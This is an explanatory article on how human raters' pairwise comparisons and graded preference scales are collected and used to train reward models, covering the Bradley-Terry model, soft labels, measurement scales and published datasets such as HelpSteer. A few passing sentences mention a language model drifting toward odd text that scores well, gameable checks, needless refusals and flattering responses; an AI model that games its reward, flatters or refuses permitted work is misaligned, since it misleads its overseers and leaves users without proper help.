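# Asking human raters how strongly they prefer one AI response to another: scales, calibration and reliability

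## How human comparisons are used to train language models

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, and then usually on example answers written by people. Neither step teaches the model much about which of two passable answers people would prefer, so developers show people, called raters, two responses to the same prompt (the question or instruction that a user types) and ask which is better. This task is called a pairwise comparison. Many projects also ask raters how much better the chosen response is, and their answer is called a degree of preference.

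Training on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives two practical reasons for it. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer that a model could imitate.

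### One comparison, from the screen to the model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a small task, summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date the next day, when he and a woman will cycle to the beach, and asks for tips. One machine-written summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Another mentions that it is his first date ever, that they will cycle there and that he is a bit nervous. Suppose a rater reads the post and judges how faithfully each summary conveys it to somebody who will read only the summary. The rater picks the second because it keeps more of what worries the writer.

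The project then stores the post, the two summaries and the choice. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of these comparisons and used them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. They started from a language model that could already summarize and added an output layer that returns a single number. During fitting, the reward model scores both summaries in a pair, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the summary the rater chose gets the higher score. After enough comparisons, the model can score summaries that no rater has seen.

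The last step trains the language model itself. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable in future. Without some restraint, the language model could drift towards odd text that scores well only because nothing like it appeared among the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drift:

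training score = reward − β × ln(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the original model)

The constant β sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point. If β is 0.1 and training has made a summary ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the longer summaries that models trained this way wrote, and correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5%.

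Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and, to collect comparisons faster, had each one rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but those 36 pairs are much less informative than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other raters with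 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

"Comes out higher" needs an exact form before anyone can fit a reward model. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It rests on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the reward difference d, the score of A minus the score of B:

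p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here p is the probability that the rater prefers A, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, then d is 1, e^(−1) is 0.37, and p is 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. This predicts that A would win about 73 of 100 such comparisons. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95, so each further unit adds less to the probability.

Scores of 3 and 2 lead to the same prediction as scores of 0 and −1, so a single score has no meaning until somebody fixes a zero. Stiennon and colleagues did this by shifting all scores until the reference summaries averaged 0. The reward difference, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, represents the log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, so a difference of one unit means probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The reward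 difference therefore measures strength of preference even when raters only choose between responses, because it depends on how regularly their choices go the same way over similar pairs.

This basic model uses one set of scores for all raters. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. One fix is to multiply d by a number for each rater's reliability. When d is 1, a rater whose number is 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one whose number is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A single number per rater is still crude, because the same person may judge code well and poetry badly.

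### Hard labels and soft labels

Fitting also requires a target for each comparison and a loss, which measures how far the prediction p lies from the target. A hard label is a target that names one response as the winner. The standard cross-entropy loss for a hard label is

loss = −ln(p) if the rater chose A, and −ln(1 − p) if the rater chose B.

When p is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

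A soft label is a target z between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that a rater prefers A. The loss becomes a weighted mixture of the two cases:

loss = −z × ln(p) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − p)

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) fit reward models with this loss in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. When z is 1 or 0, the loss equals the one for hard labels. When z is 0.75 and p is 0.73, it is 0.75 × 0.31 + 0.25 × 1.31, or 0.56.

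Soft and hard labels train the model towards different reward differences. For a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.75, which happens at a reward difference of 1.10, and it rises if the difference grows further. The loss for a hard label keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.31 at a difference of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. In practice, other comparisons limit the difference, because some raters make the opposite choice on the same pair or a similar one. If three out of four raters choose A, the average of their four hard-label losses is exactly the loss for a single soft label of 0.75.

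Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a more general version of that equality. Coarse and fine labels lead to the same expected loss, provided that on average they match the share of the population that prefers A. Any advantage of finer labels must therefore appear when the number of comparisons is limited, as it always is, and it depends on raters' answers meeting that condition. Later sections cover how developers convert answers such as "slightly better" into numbers and which other losses use preference strength.

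Direct preference optimization (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but replaces each response's reward with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model.

### What a plain choice leaves out

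Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of responses from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. The other, which we can call A, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. A rater picks A, and the stored label is "A wins". In a hypothetical second pair, both responses name Ramaphosa and only A adds the advice. A rater who has to choose may well pick A with only a slight preference, and the stored label would still be "A wins".

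These two comparisons have the same effect on a reward model that starts by giving both responses in each pair the same reward. Training changes the reward difference in proportion to z − p, which is 0.5 in both cases because the hard label is 1 and the prediction is 0.5. If the developers knew that 98 in 100 raters would reject the wrong name and 55 in 100 would choose the version with the advice, they could use soft labels of 0.98 and 0.55. Then z − p would be 0.48 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second, making the first change about ten times as large. The reward differences would settle near 3.9 for the plain mistake and 0.2 for the near-tie.

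In a large dataset, many near-ties cancel out because raters who hardly care split about evenly. They don't cancel out when the raters all lean slightly in one direction. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from raters' choices into the finished model. He also shows how noisy such data can be with a comparison he was given while using ChatGPT, in which the two responses had almost the same content.

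Developers can recover the strength of a preference, which a binary choice doesn't record, by showing every pair to many raters and counting the votes, but this costs many times as much. It is cheaper to have one rater answer on a graded scale, an ordered set of answers such as slightly better, better and much better for each response. Lambert notes that some projects collect graded answers but reduce them to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

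Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response still leaves out some information. Even "much better" is relative to the other response shown, and both may be wrong. A single score does not show whether raters were divided, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Position*. They also question the more basic assumption that a rater who gives an answer has a preference at all. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, but they expect more problems with ambiguous or value-laden ones.

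### Human preference data in 2026

For tasks with checkable answers, developers no longer need a reward model. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs tests on generated code, and the result is the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, says that such checks cost almost nothing, return the same score every time and are hard to game as long as the check matches the goal. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes the same distinction between easily verified mathematics and coding and hard-to-verify tasks.

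*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, illustrates the proportions. The first and main stage of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards in 21 environments, including mathematics, code, science and tool use. The second stage covered software engineering, and the third used RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. The reward for RLHF came from a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about responses in words before it scores them. NVIDIA's developers trained this reward model on human comparisons, partly from their own HelpSteer3 dataset and partly from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the responses of two models. They also used the reward model during the first stage, so human preferences had some influence there too.

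Generative reward models are replacing the Bradley-Terry reward model in some projects. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the change by citing several studies in which generative reward models generalized better. These models still learn from human comparisons.

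Other developers have reduced the role of human raters further. For hard-to-verify tasks, the DeepSeek team in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced conventional reward models with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and had the language model act as its own judge. The team reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. A drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and collected no new labels. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI feedback behind the best-known commercial models is unknown.

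Safety training now uses other signals alongside human preferences. The judge for Nemotron 3 Super follows written principles, which the developers used to steer the model's behaviour on safety and identity. They also trained the model against jailbreaks and needless refusals in the verifiable-reward stage. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), one verifiable-reward stage covers both safety and chat. The safety portion of the preference data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* is synthetic.

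Personalization depends more directly on people, because no program can check which tone a particular user likes. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take in information about the rater, so that one response can have different scores for different people. Developers of such models also have to decide whether to estimate the average preference, a subgroup's or one person's.

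Human comparisons are also used to evaluate models. Arena asks visitors which of two responses they prefer and allows ties, and Lambert reports that companies across the industry use this format to compare models. When the aim is to learn which model people prefer, these choices measure that directly.

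## What a degree of preference can mean

A rater who answers "A is much better" may mean that the gap in quality is large, that they are certain A is better, or that almost anyone would choose A. These are separate quantities, but they are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A developer who collects one and trains on it as if it were another will give some comparisons far too much weight and others too little.

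### Size, confidence and share

The size of a preference is the difference in value between the two responses. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines it using a utility function u, which gives each response a number, with a higher number for the response the rater prefers. The size of a preference for A over B is then u(A) − u(B).

Confidence is the rater's probability, between 0.5 and 1, that the response they picked is better by the standard in the instructions. A rater with a confidence of 0.6 expects about four in ten such choices to be wrong.

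Share is a fact about other people. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define it by imagining a rater drawn at random:

population preference for A over B = probability that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers A to B

This definition involves no scores, so it makes sense whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is correct. It needs a specified population, however. In their paper on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues take the population to be everyone who uses the language and treat each rater as a random draw from it. The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT, about 40 people, were far from a random sample of that population. The definition also needs a rule for ties. If "the same" counts as half a vote, and 60% of the population prefer A while 40% see no difference, the population preference is 0.8.

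Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which the size of a preference changes but the share of raters who hold it barely does. In one comparison, the two responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly 100% of raters would pick the better response in both comparisons, and be certain of it, but their preference would be larger in the second.

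A rater's confidence can also be low when the size of the difference is large. Suppose two responses recommend different doses of a medicine, one safe and one harmful, and a rater without medical training thinks it 60% likely that A has the safe dose. Suppose also that the safe dose is worth 10 units more than the harmful one. The rater could honestly answer "much better", because the gap is 10 if A is the safe choice, or "slightly better", because the expected gap is only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Nine in ten pharmacists might choose A, and that share doesn't depend on how confident the rater is.

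On questions of taste, a rater's confidence in a preference can differ from the share of people who would agree with it. One prompt in MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. A rater who likes short answers may be certain of preferring the 53-word response while knowing that many people would choose the longer one.

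### Two pairs and ten raters

These distinctions matter when a project combines several raters' answers into one number. In pair 1, all ten raters say that A is slightly better. In pair 2, six say that A is much better and four say that B is much better. Counting the votes for A gives soft labels of 1.0 for pair 1 and 0.6 for pair 2.

A project could instead convert each answer into a probability and take the average. Suppose it takes "slightly better" to mean 0.65 and "much better" to mean 0.95, so that "B is much better" becomes 0.05 for A:

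pair 1: (10 × 0.65) / 10 = 0.65

pair 2: (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.59

Averaging the probabilities removes much of the contrast between the two pairs. When both responses start with equal rewards, the first push towards A (the soft label minus 0.5) is five times as strong for pair 1 as for pair 2 if the labels come from votes, but less than twice as strong if they come from averaged probabilities. If the project had taken "slightly better" to mean 0.58, pair 1 would have had a lower average than pair 2.

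In pair 1, 0.65 is a poor estimate of the population preference. If 65% of the population preferred A, ten raters drawn at random would all choose A only 1.3% of the time (0.65 to the power of 10). The raters who answered "slightly better" were probably describing the size of the difference, but the conversion treated their answers as estimates of the share of people who prefer A. A label of 1.0 is too extreme, since ten votes out of ten are compatible with a population preference anywhere from about 0.72 upwards (a 95% confidence interval). For six out of ten, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, so the votes in pair 2 don't show which response most people prefer.

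A single number between 0 and 1 can't represent both that raters are divided on pair 2 and that those on each side feel strongly. A developer who needs both facts has to store the votes and the stated degrees of preference separately.

Such splits are fairly common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of the examples in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a gap of two points or more as a significant preference. Most of the disagreements they examined came from differences in taste or interpretation rather than mistakes. Yet the Bradley-Terry reward models they trained favoured one response about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained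 on every rater's answer instead of the majority's.

### Why the Bradley-Terry model ties size to choice probability

The link between size and share runs through noise. Suppose that a rater never perceives the difference D = u(A) − u(B) exactly. On each occasion the rater perceives D plus a random error, and picks A if the total is above zero. When D is large, only a rare and large error leads to the choice of B. When D is close to zero, the error decides. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, and have a spread of s, the probability of choosing A is

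p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/s))

Setting s to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it similarly, as a special case of a model in which the scores themselves are random. That derivation also has to fix the scale at 1.

Choices alone reveal only the ratio D/s, where D is the difference in quality between two responses and s is the spread of raters' errors in judging it. A spelling error might have a D of 0.1 and an s of 0.02, because hardly anybody could mistake the error for an improvement. Dangerous medical advice might have a D of 10 and an s of 2. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so the probability p that a rater chooses the better response is 0.993 for both, and a reward model that fits the choices perfectly gives both pairs the same reward difference. Reward differences therefore measure the size of D only if s is the same in every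 comparison.

A similar condition applies to groups of raters, who differ in their tastes as well as their errors. In pair 1, the raters' values of D seem to be small and close together, and the share is 1.0. In pair 2, the values are large and far apart on both sides of zero, and the share is 0.6, even though every rater feels more strongly than in pair 1.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions. Preferences must be transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number must capture the quality of a response, and answers must be independent across pairs. The guide adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

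Because only reward differences count, the sizes of preferences must also add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each step is one unit of reward, so A should beat C by two units, or 88% of the time. Anybody can test this with enough repeated comparisons. The prediction fails badly when preferences run in a circle, which happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). A rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no set of three scores can reproduce those choices. The same review cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of rater types behind them; researchers need rankings of three or more responses to do that.

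A developer who trains a language model to maximize average reward accepts, at least as an approximation, that the size of a preference is linked to the probability that raters choose the preferred response, because a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another in the average. Kaufmann and colleagues accept this link in part. They agree that a reward model can learn something about the size of preferences from choices, but consider this difficult when raters see each comparison only once, as in most large projects.

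Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often a model wins does not show how much better it is. They imagine one model that corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units, and a rival that improves two other answers by 0.2 units each. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, although the correction is worth 250 times as much as the rival's two improvements combined. They prove that no algorithm can always select the better model if it is given only which response raters chose, and not how strongly they preferred it.

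One study also tried to measure the size of a preference directly, by asking five raters how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 comparisons. The stated value was 6.34 when a full answer about data structures beat a response that consisted only of "#NAME?", and 0.13 when both responses dealt with the question and one was somewhat more informative. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict.

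The Bradley-Terry model requires logistic errors around the difference for any given pair, but it doesn't restrict how differences vary from one pair to the next. This makes another of their arguments against the model seem weaker, which is that the amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve.

Response times could make the assumption about noise less important. In the drift-diffusion model, an account of decision-making from psychology, evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger, so strong preferences lead to quicker choices. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and found a correlation of only −0.05 between the time raters took and how much they agreed. The raters also spent that time judging other qualities and justifying their answers, which may have hidden any effect.

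Agreement among four raters was a much more useful signal than a single rater's statement that a preference was slight or clear. Using agreement raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry baseline. Using the stated degree raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. This is poor evidence that stated degrees fail to capture the size of a preference, because the agreement signal used four people's answers where the stated degree used one, and the benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model ranks the right response first.

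### Ordinal and interval scales

Projects usually store graded answers as numbers, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", with a minus sign when the rater prefers B. These numbers form an ordinal scale, which means they show only the order of preference strength, so 1, 2 and 6 would work just as well. On an interval scale, equal steps between numbers stand for equal steps in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. An interval scale can be changed only by multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit.

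Averaging the codes 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps between them are equal. The average is 1.0 for pair 1 and (6 × 3 − 4 × 3) / 10, or 0.6, for pair 2, so pair 1 appears to show the stronger preference. With the codes 1, 2 and 6, the same answers average 1.0 and 1.2, which reverses the order. The order reverses whenever "much better" counts for more than five times as much as "slightly better", and the answers don't show whether it should.

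The median, the middle answer when all ten are sorted, is the same under any such recoding. But the median for pair 2 is "A is much better", which doesn't show that four raters strongly disagree.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens named these types of scale in the 1940s. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains his rule that researchers should use only statistics that don't change when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes his view that, with only a rank order, it is "of questionable propriety to compute means and standard deviations".

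Statisticians have never agreed on how strictly to apply the distinction between ordinal and interval scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply the typology ignore both its early critics and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection doesn't show that the steps on a graded preference scale are equal. Researchers who still want to average the ratings can repeat the analysis with different sets of numbers assigned to the steps and check whether the conclusion holds.

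Economists draw a similar line between ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility, which also allows comparisons between differences. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains how choices under risk can give those differences a meaning, an idea that he takes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Applied to the earlier cases, the method offers a rater two coin tosses. One toss yields either accurate medical advice or a text with a spelling error, and the other yields either dangerous medical advice or the corrected text. A rater whose choices follow the theory picks the first toss exactly when

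½ u(accurate) + ½ u(misspelled) > ½ u(dangerous) + ½ u(corrected)

Rearranging gives u(accurate) − u(dangerous) > u(corrected) − u(misspelled). The choice of toss therefore shows that correcting the advice matters more to this rater than correcting the spelling, without the rater having to use a word like "much". Harsanyi rejects Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls's objection that such utilities merely express people's attitudes to gambling.

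### Comparing intensity between people

Coin tosses let us compare differences within one person. If the developer wants the response that does the most good overall, Pair 2 requires comparing different people, because six raters prefer A and four prefer B. A wins by six to four if all ten care equally, but B wins if each of the four cares more than one and a half times as much as each of the six. Economists have argued for a century about whether a statement like "the four care more" has any factual content.

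Robbins (1932) argued that observation cannot show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. He was responding to a popular case for redistribution, which held that an extra pound is worth less to the rich than to the poor and that transfers between them therefore raise total satisfaction. He accepted that an observer can find out whether one person prefers n to m by asking or by watching what the person chooses. But if two people disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from an income, neither asking them nor testing their blood would show who is right. Robbins knew that people make such comparisons every day. He held that they rest on conventions, such as the assumption that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction, and that ranking one person's preference above another's in importance is a value judgement. In a later comment, *Interpersonal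 Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), he called the practical implications of his differences with other economists very slender.

Harsanyi replied that a judgement can be unreliable without being meaningless. He separated comparisons of levels (who is better off) from comparisons of differences (who would gain more). Adding up benefits requires only comparisons of differences, while Rawls's principle of looking first to the worst-off requires comparisons of levels. Harsanyi proposed that everybody's utility follows the same psychological laws, and that people vary because of their upbringing, experience and genetic make-up. Someone who knew those laws could work out what another person gains from a change, but nobody knows them, so he expected significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures. He also admitted that one kind of case may be impossible to resolve,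 in which people claim great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art that does not move the observer. Many disagreements about the style of a response look more like this case than like comparisons of hunger or pain.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparisons of utility between people. His proposed unit, taken from the economist Francis Edgeworth, is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. A reward difference has a rather similar unit, since it measures quality differences relative to the errors people make in perceiving them. Ng's unit therefore has a version of the spelling problem. A copy editor who notices twenty grades of difference where most readers notice two would count for ten times as much, and it is far from obvious that the editor has ten times as much at stake.

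Even a perfect comparison of how strongly people want something would not reliably show how much satisfaction they get from it. The economist Pigou pointed out in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that the two are not always proportional, partly because people wrongly expect to enjoy things. A rater may strongly prefer a flattering response and get little from it.

People who build preference datasets settle these questions by convention. Whitfill and Slocum treat all their data as evidence about a single preference, the developer's, which removes the problem in theory. But their amounts come from several people, so they divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. This gives every rater's amounts the same spread, but also removes any real difference between a rater who cares a great deal about most responses and one who hardly cares. Without this step, the amounts would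 partly reflect how much money each rater has, which is the difficulty Robbins started from.

Liu and colleagues avoid comparing raters' feelings by defining each answer as the share of the population that would prefer the response, so "slightly better", for example, means 75%. Raters estimate a number that researchers could check with a large enough poll. Liu and colleagues assume that these estimates are right on average, and compare them to the 787 guesses at the weight of an ox that Francis Galton reported in 1907, which averaged 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198.

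Counting votes also doesn't require comparing how strongly raters feel. But giving each rater one vote is a convention of the kind Robbins described, and under it A wins pair 2 however strongly the other four raters object.

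## Scales for recording a degree of preference

The wording of a scale largely determines whether a project measures the size of a preference, the rater's confidence or a mixture of the two. Published projects have offered raters between five and nine ordered answers. Some allow a tie and others force a choice. Few tell raters how much better a response must be to count as "better" rather than "slightly better".

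### Scales used in published projects

Stiennon and colleagues had raters use a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other, with the option to express indifference. Before reading the original post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss once one knows the full story. Since raters might use the scale differently, the researchers worked out how high each rater's stated confidence had to be before they could expect that rater to agree with them 80% of the time. When choosing between reward models, they tested the models only on comparisons above that level.

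In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic built the scale into a chat window. Raters talked to a model, saw two responses at every turn, marked which was more helpful and how strongly they preferred it, and then continued the conversation. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response, so a strong rating meant the chosen response was much worse. Lambert describes the scale as having eight points, with no midpoint. The researchers let raters decide what "helpful" meant, discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

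Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) chose a response and then rated it on a four-level scale as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The last level covers both raters who are sure the difference is tiny and raters who cannot judge it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) also describes a four-level scale, but its lowest level is "marginally better". Raters could also edit the response they chose to improve it.

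NVIDIA's two public datasets use the same scale, which has three strengths of preference in each direction and a separate answer for pairs in which neither response is valid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it for over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a shorter, five-point scale to study whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them. The 87 participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They marked which answer they would prefer to receive, with "about the same" as the middle option.

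| Dataset | Described by | What raters could answer | Ordered answers | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Confidence that one summary is better | 9 | Yes |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data, 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Strength of preference for the more helpful (or more harmful) response | 8 | No |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Touvron and colleagues | Significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better or unsure | 8 | No, but "unsure" is part of the lowest level |
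| Llama 3, 2024 | Dubey and colleagues | Significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | 8 | No |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Much better, better, slightly better; or neither response is valid | 6, plus "neither" | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Wang, Zeng and colleagues | The same as HelpSteer2-Preference | 6, plus "neither" | No |
| Chatbot memory, 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Much better, slightly better, about the same | 5 | Yes |

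### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2-Preference

For HelpSteer2-Preference, the vendor Scale AI gave each prompt and its two responses to three to five raters, who worked independently. Each rater first scored both responses on five-point scales (0 to 4) for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then chose one of the seven answers and wrote a justification.

The guidelines put the grounds for a preference in order. Following the instructions in the prompt came first, then factual correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They also tied each strength to particular kinds of difference:

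- "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste, and only when the responses were equally good at following instructions and equally correct.
- "Better" was for a clear advantage over a response that was still acceptable, among other cases.
- "Much better" applied when only one response was correct, when only one followed all the instructions, or when they differed greatly in readability.

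In one of the worked examples, the prompt is a request for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, listed with lower-case letters starting from d. One response follows these instructions, while the other uses capitals and includes the false claim that exercise adds oxygen to the air, so the first is rated "much better". In another example, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the one with better formatting and a few more facts is rated "slightly better".

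Rules like these make answers easier to reproduce, but an answer at the top level, "much better", then mostly records what kind of fault the rater found rather than how large the difference is. A correct response would be rated "much better" than one with a wrong date and also "much better" than one with a dangerous dose of medicine, although hardly anyone would call the two differences equal.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues combined the raters' answers, which were coded from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each comparison, they kept the three answers closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the comparison if those three answers spanned more than two points, which removed about 10% of comparisons. For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the comparison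 is dropped. This filtering makes the remaining answers agree much more closely than the raw ones, but it also removes some comparisons on which raters really did have opposite tastes.

### Number of points

In a common model of graded ratings, the rater perceives some difference between the responses and compares it with a series of thresholds, the points at which the rating changes from one option to the next. A scale with six ordered options needs five thresholds, and one with eight needs seven. Adding options helps only if the rater can perceive the finer differences and keep the thresholds consistent.

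Suppose that each answer covers a range one unit wide, and that the rater's errors in judging the difference follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true difference is in the middle of a range, the rater gives the matching answer 68% of the time. If the project divides each range into four, the figure for the middle of a narrower range is 20%. The finer scale loses no information, even though its answers look much less reliable, because anyone can merge them back into the original ranges. Its drawbacks are the extra effort and the risk that a rater who has to manage 23 thresholds instead of five will let them drift.

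Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited on scales of 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points did comparatively badly on reliability, validity and the ability to tell respondents apart. Scores on these measures improved up to about seven points. With more than ten points, people were less consistent when they repeated the task. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best, with seven and nine close behind.

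Most of the scales in the table fall within that range, but the comparison is only approximate. Preston and Colman's respondents judged one familiar place, whereas a rater comparing two responses has to divide the points between two directions, which leaves three or four strengths of preference in each. A five-point scale with a tie leaves only two, so "slightly better" has to cover everything from a barely visible difference to a fairly important one.

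Projects with several raters per comparison can also get finer gradations by averaging their ratings. The mean of three HelpSteer ratings moves in steps of a third of a point, although NVIDIA's developers round it. Collecting three rough ratings takes more of raters' time than collecting one careful rating.

### Ties and forced choices

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option so that raters would have to choose and would look more carefully at small differences. This reasoning has some merit. A tired rater can avoid a difficult comparison by calling it a tie, and even a slight preference contains information if most raters share it.

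Some raters have no preference, and a tie option lets them say so. If they pick at random when forced to choose, the result is correct on average but noisy. When ten indifferent raters can answer "the same", and each tie counts as half a vote for each response, the vote splits exactly 5 to 5. When they choose at random instead, the split is 7 to 3 or more uneven about a third of the time. This noise averages out over a large dataset, but errors from a habit that raters share do not.

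One such habit may be favouring whichever response comes second. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters judged the second response slightly better in 18.5% of comparisons and the first in 14.8%, a ratio of 1.25. For the two stronger degrees of preference combined, the figures are 23.1% and 21.7%, a ratio of 1.06. HelpSteer2-Preference notes that better models may have produced the second response more often. But a gap in quality would normally affect strong preferences at least as much as slight ones, so the pattern fits a small bias among undecided raters somewhat better.

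The guidelines also include a tie-break rule that raters should prefer the shorter of two responses they consider otherwise equal. This may be sensible, since raters elsewhere tend to reward length. But some "slightly better" ratings therefore reflect the rule, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes them from the rater's own slight preferences. A few raters resisted the rule and wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal.

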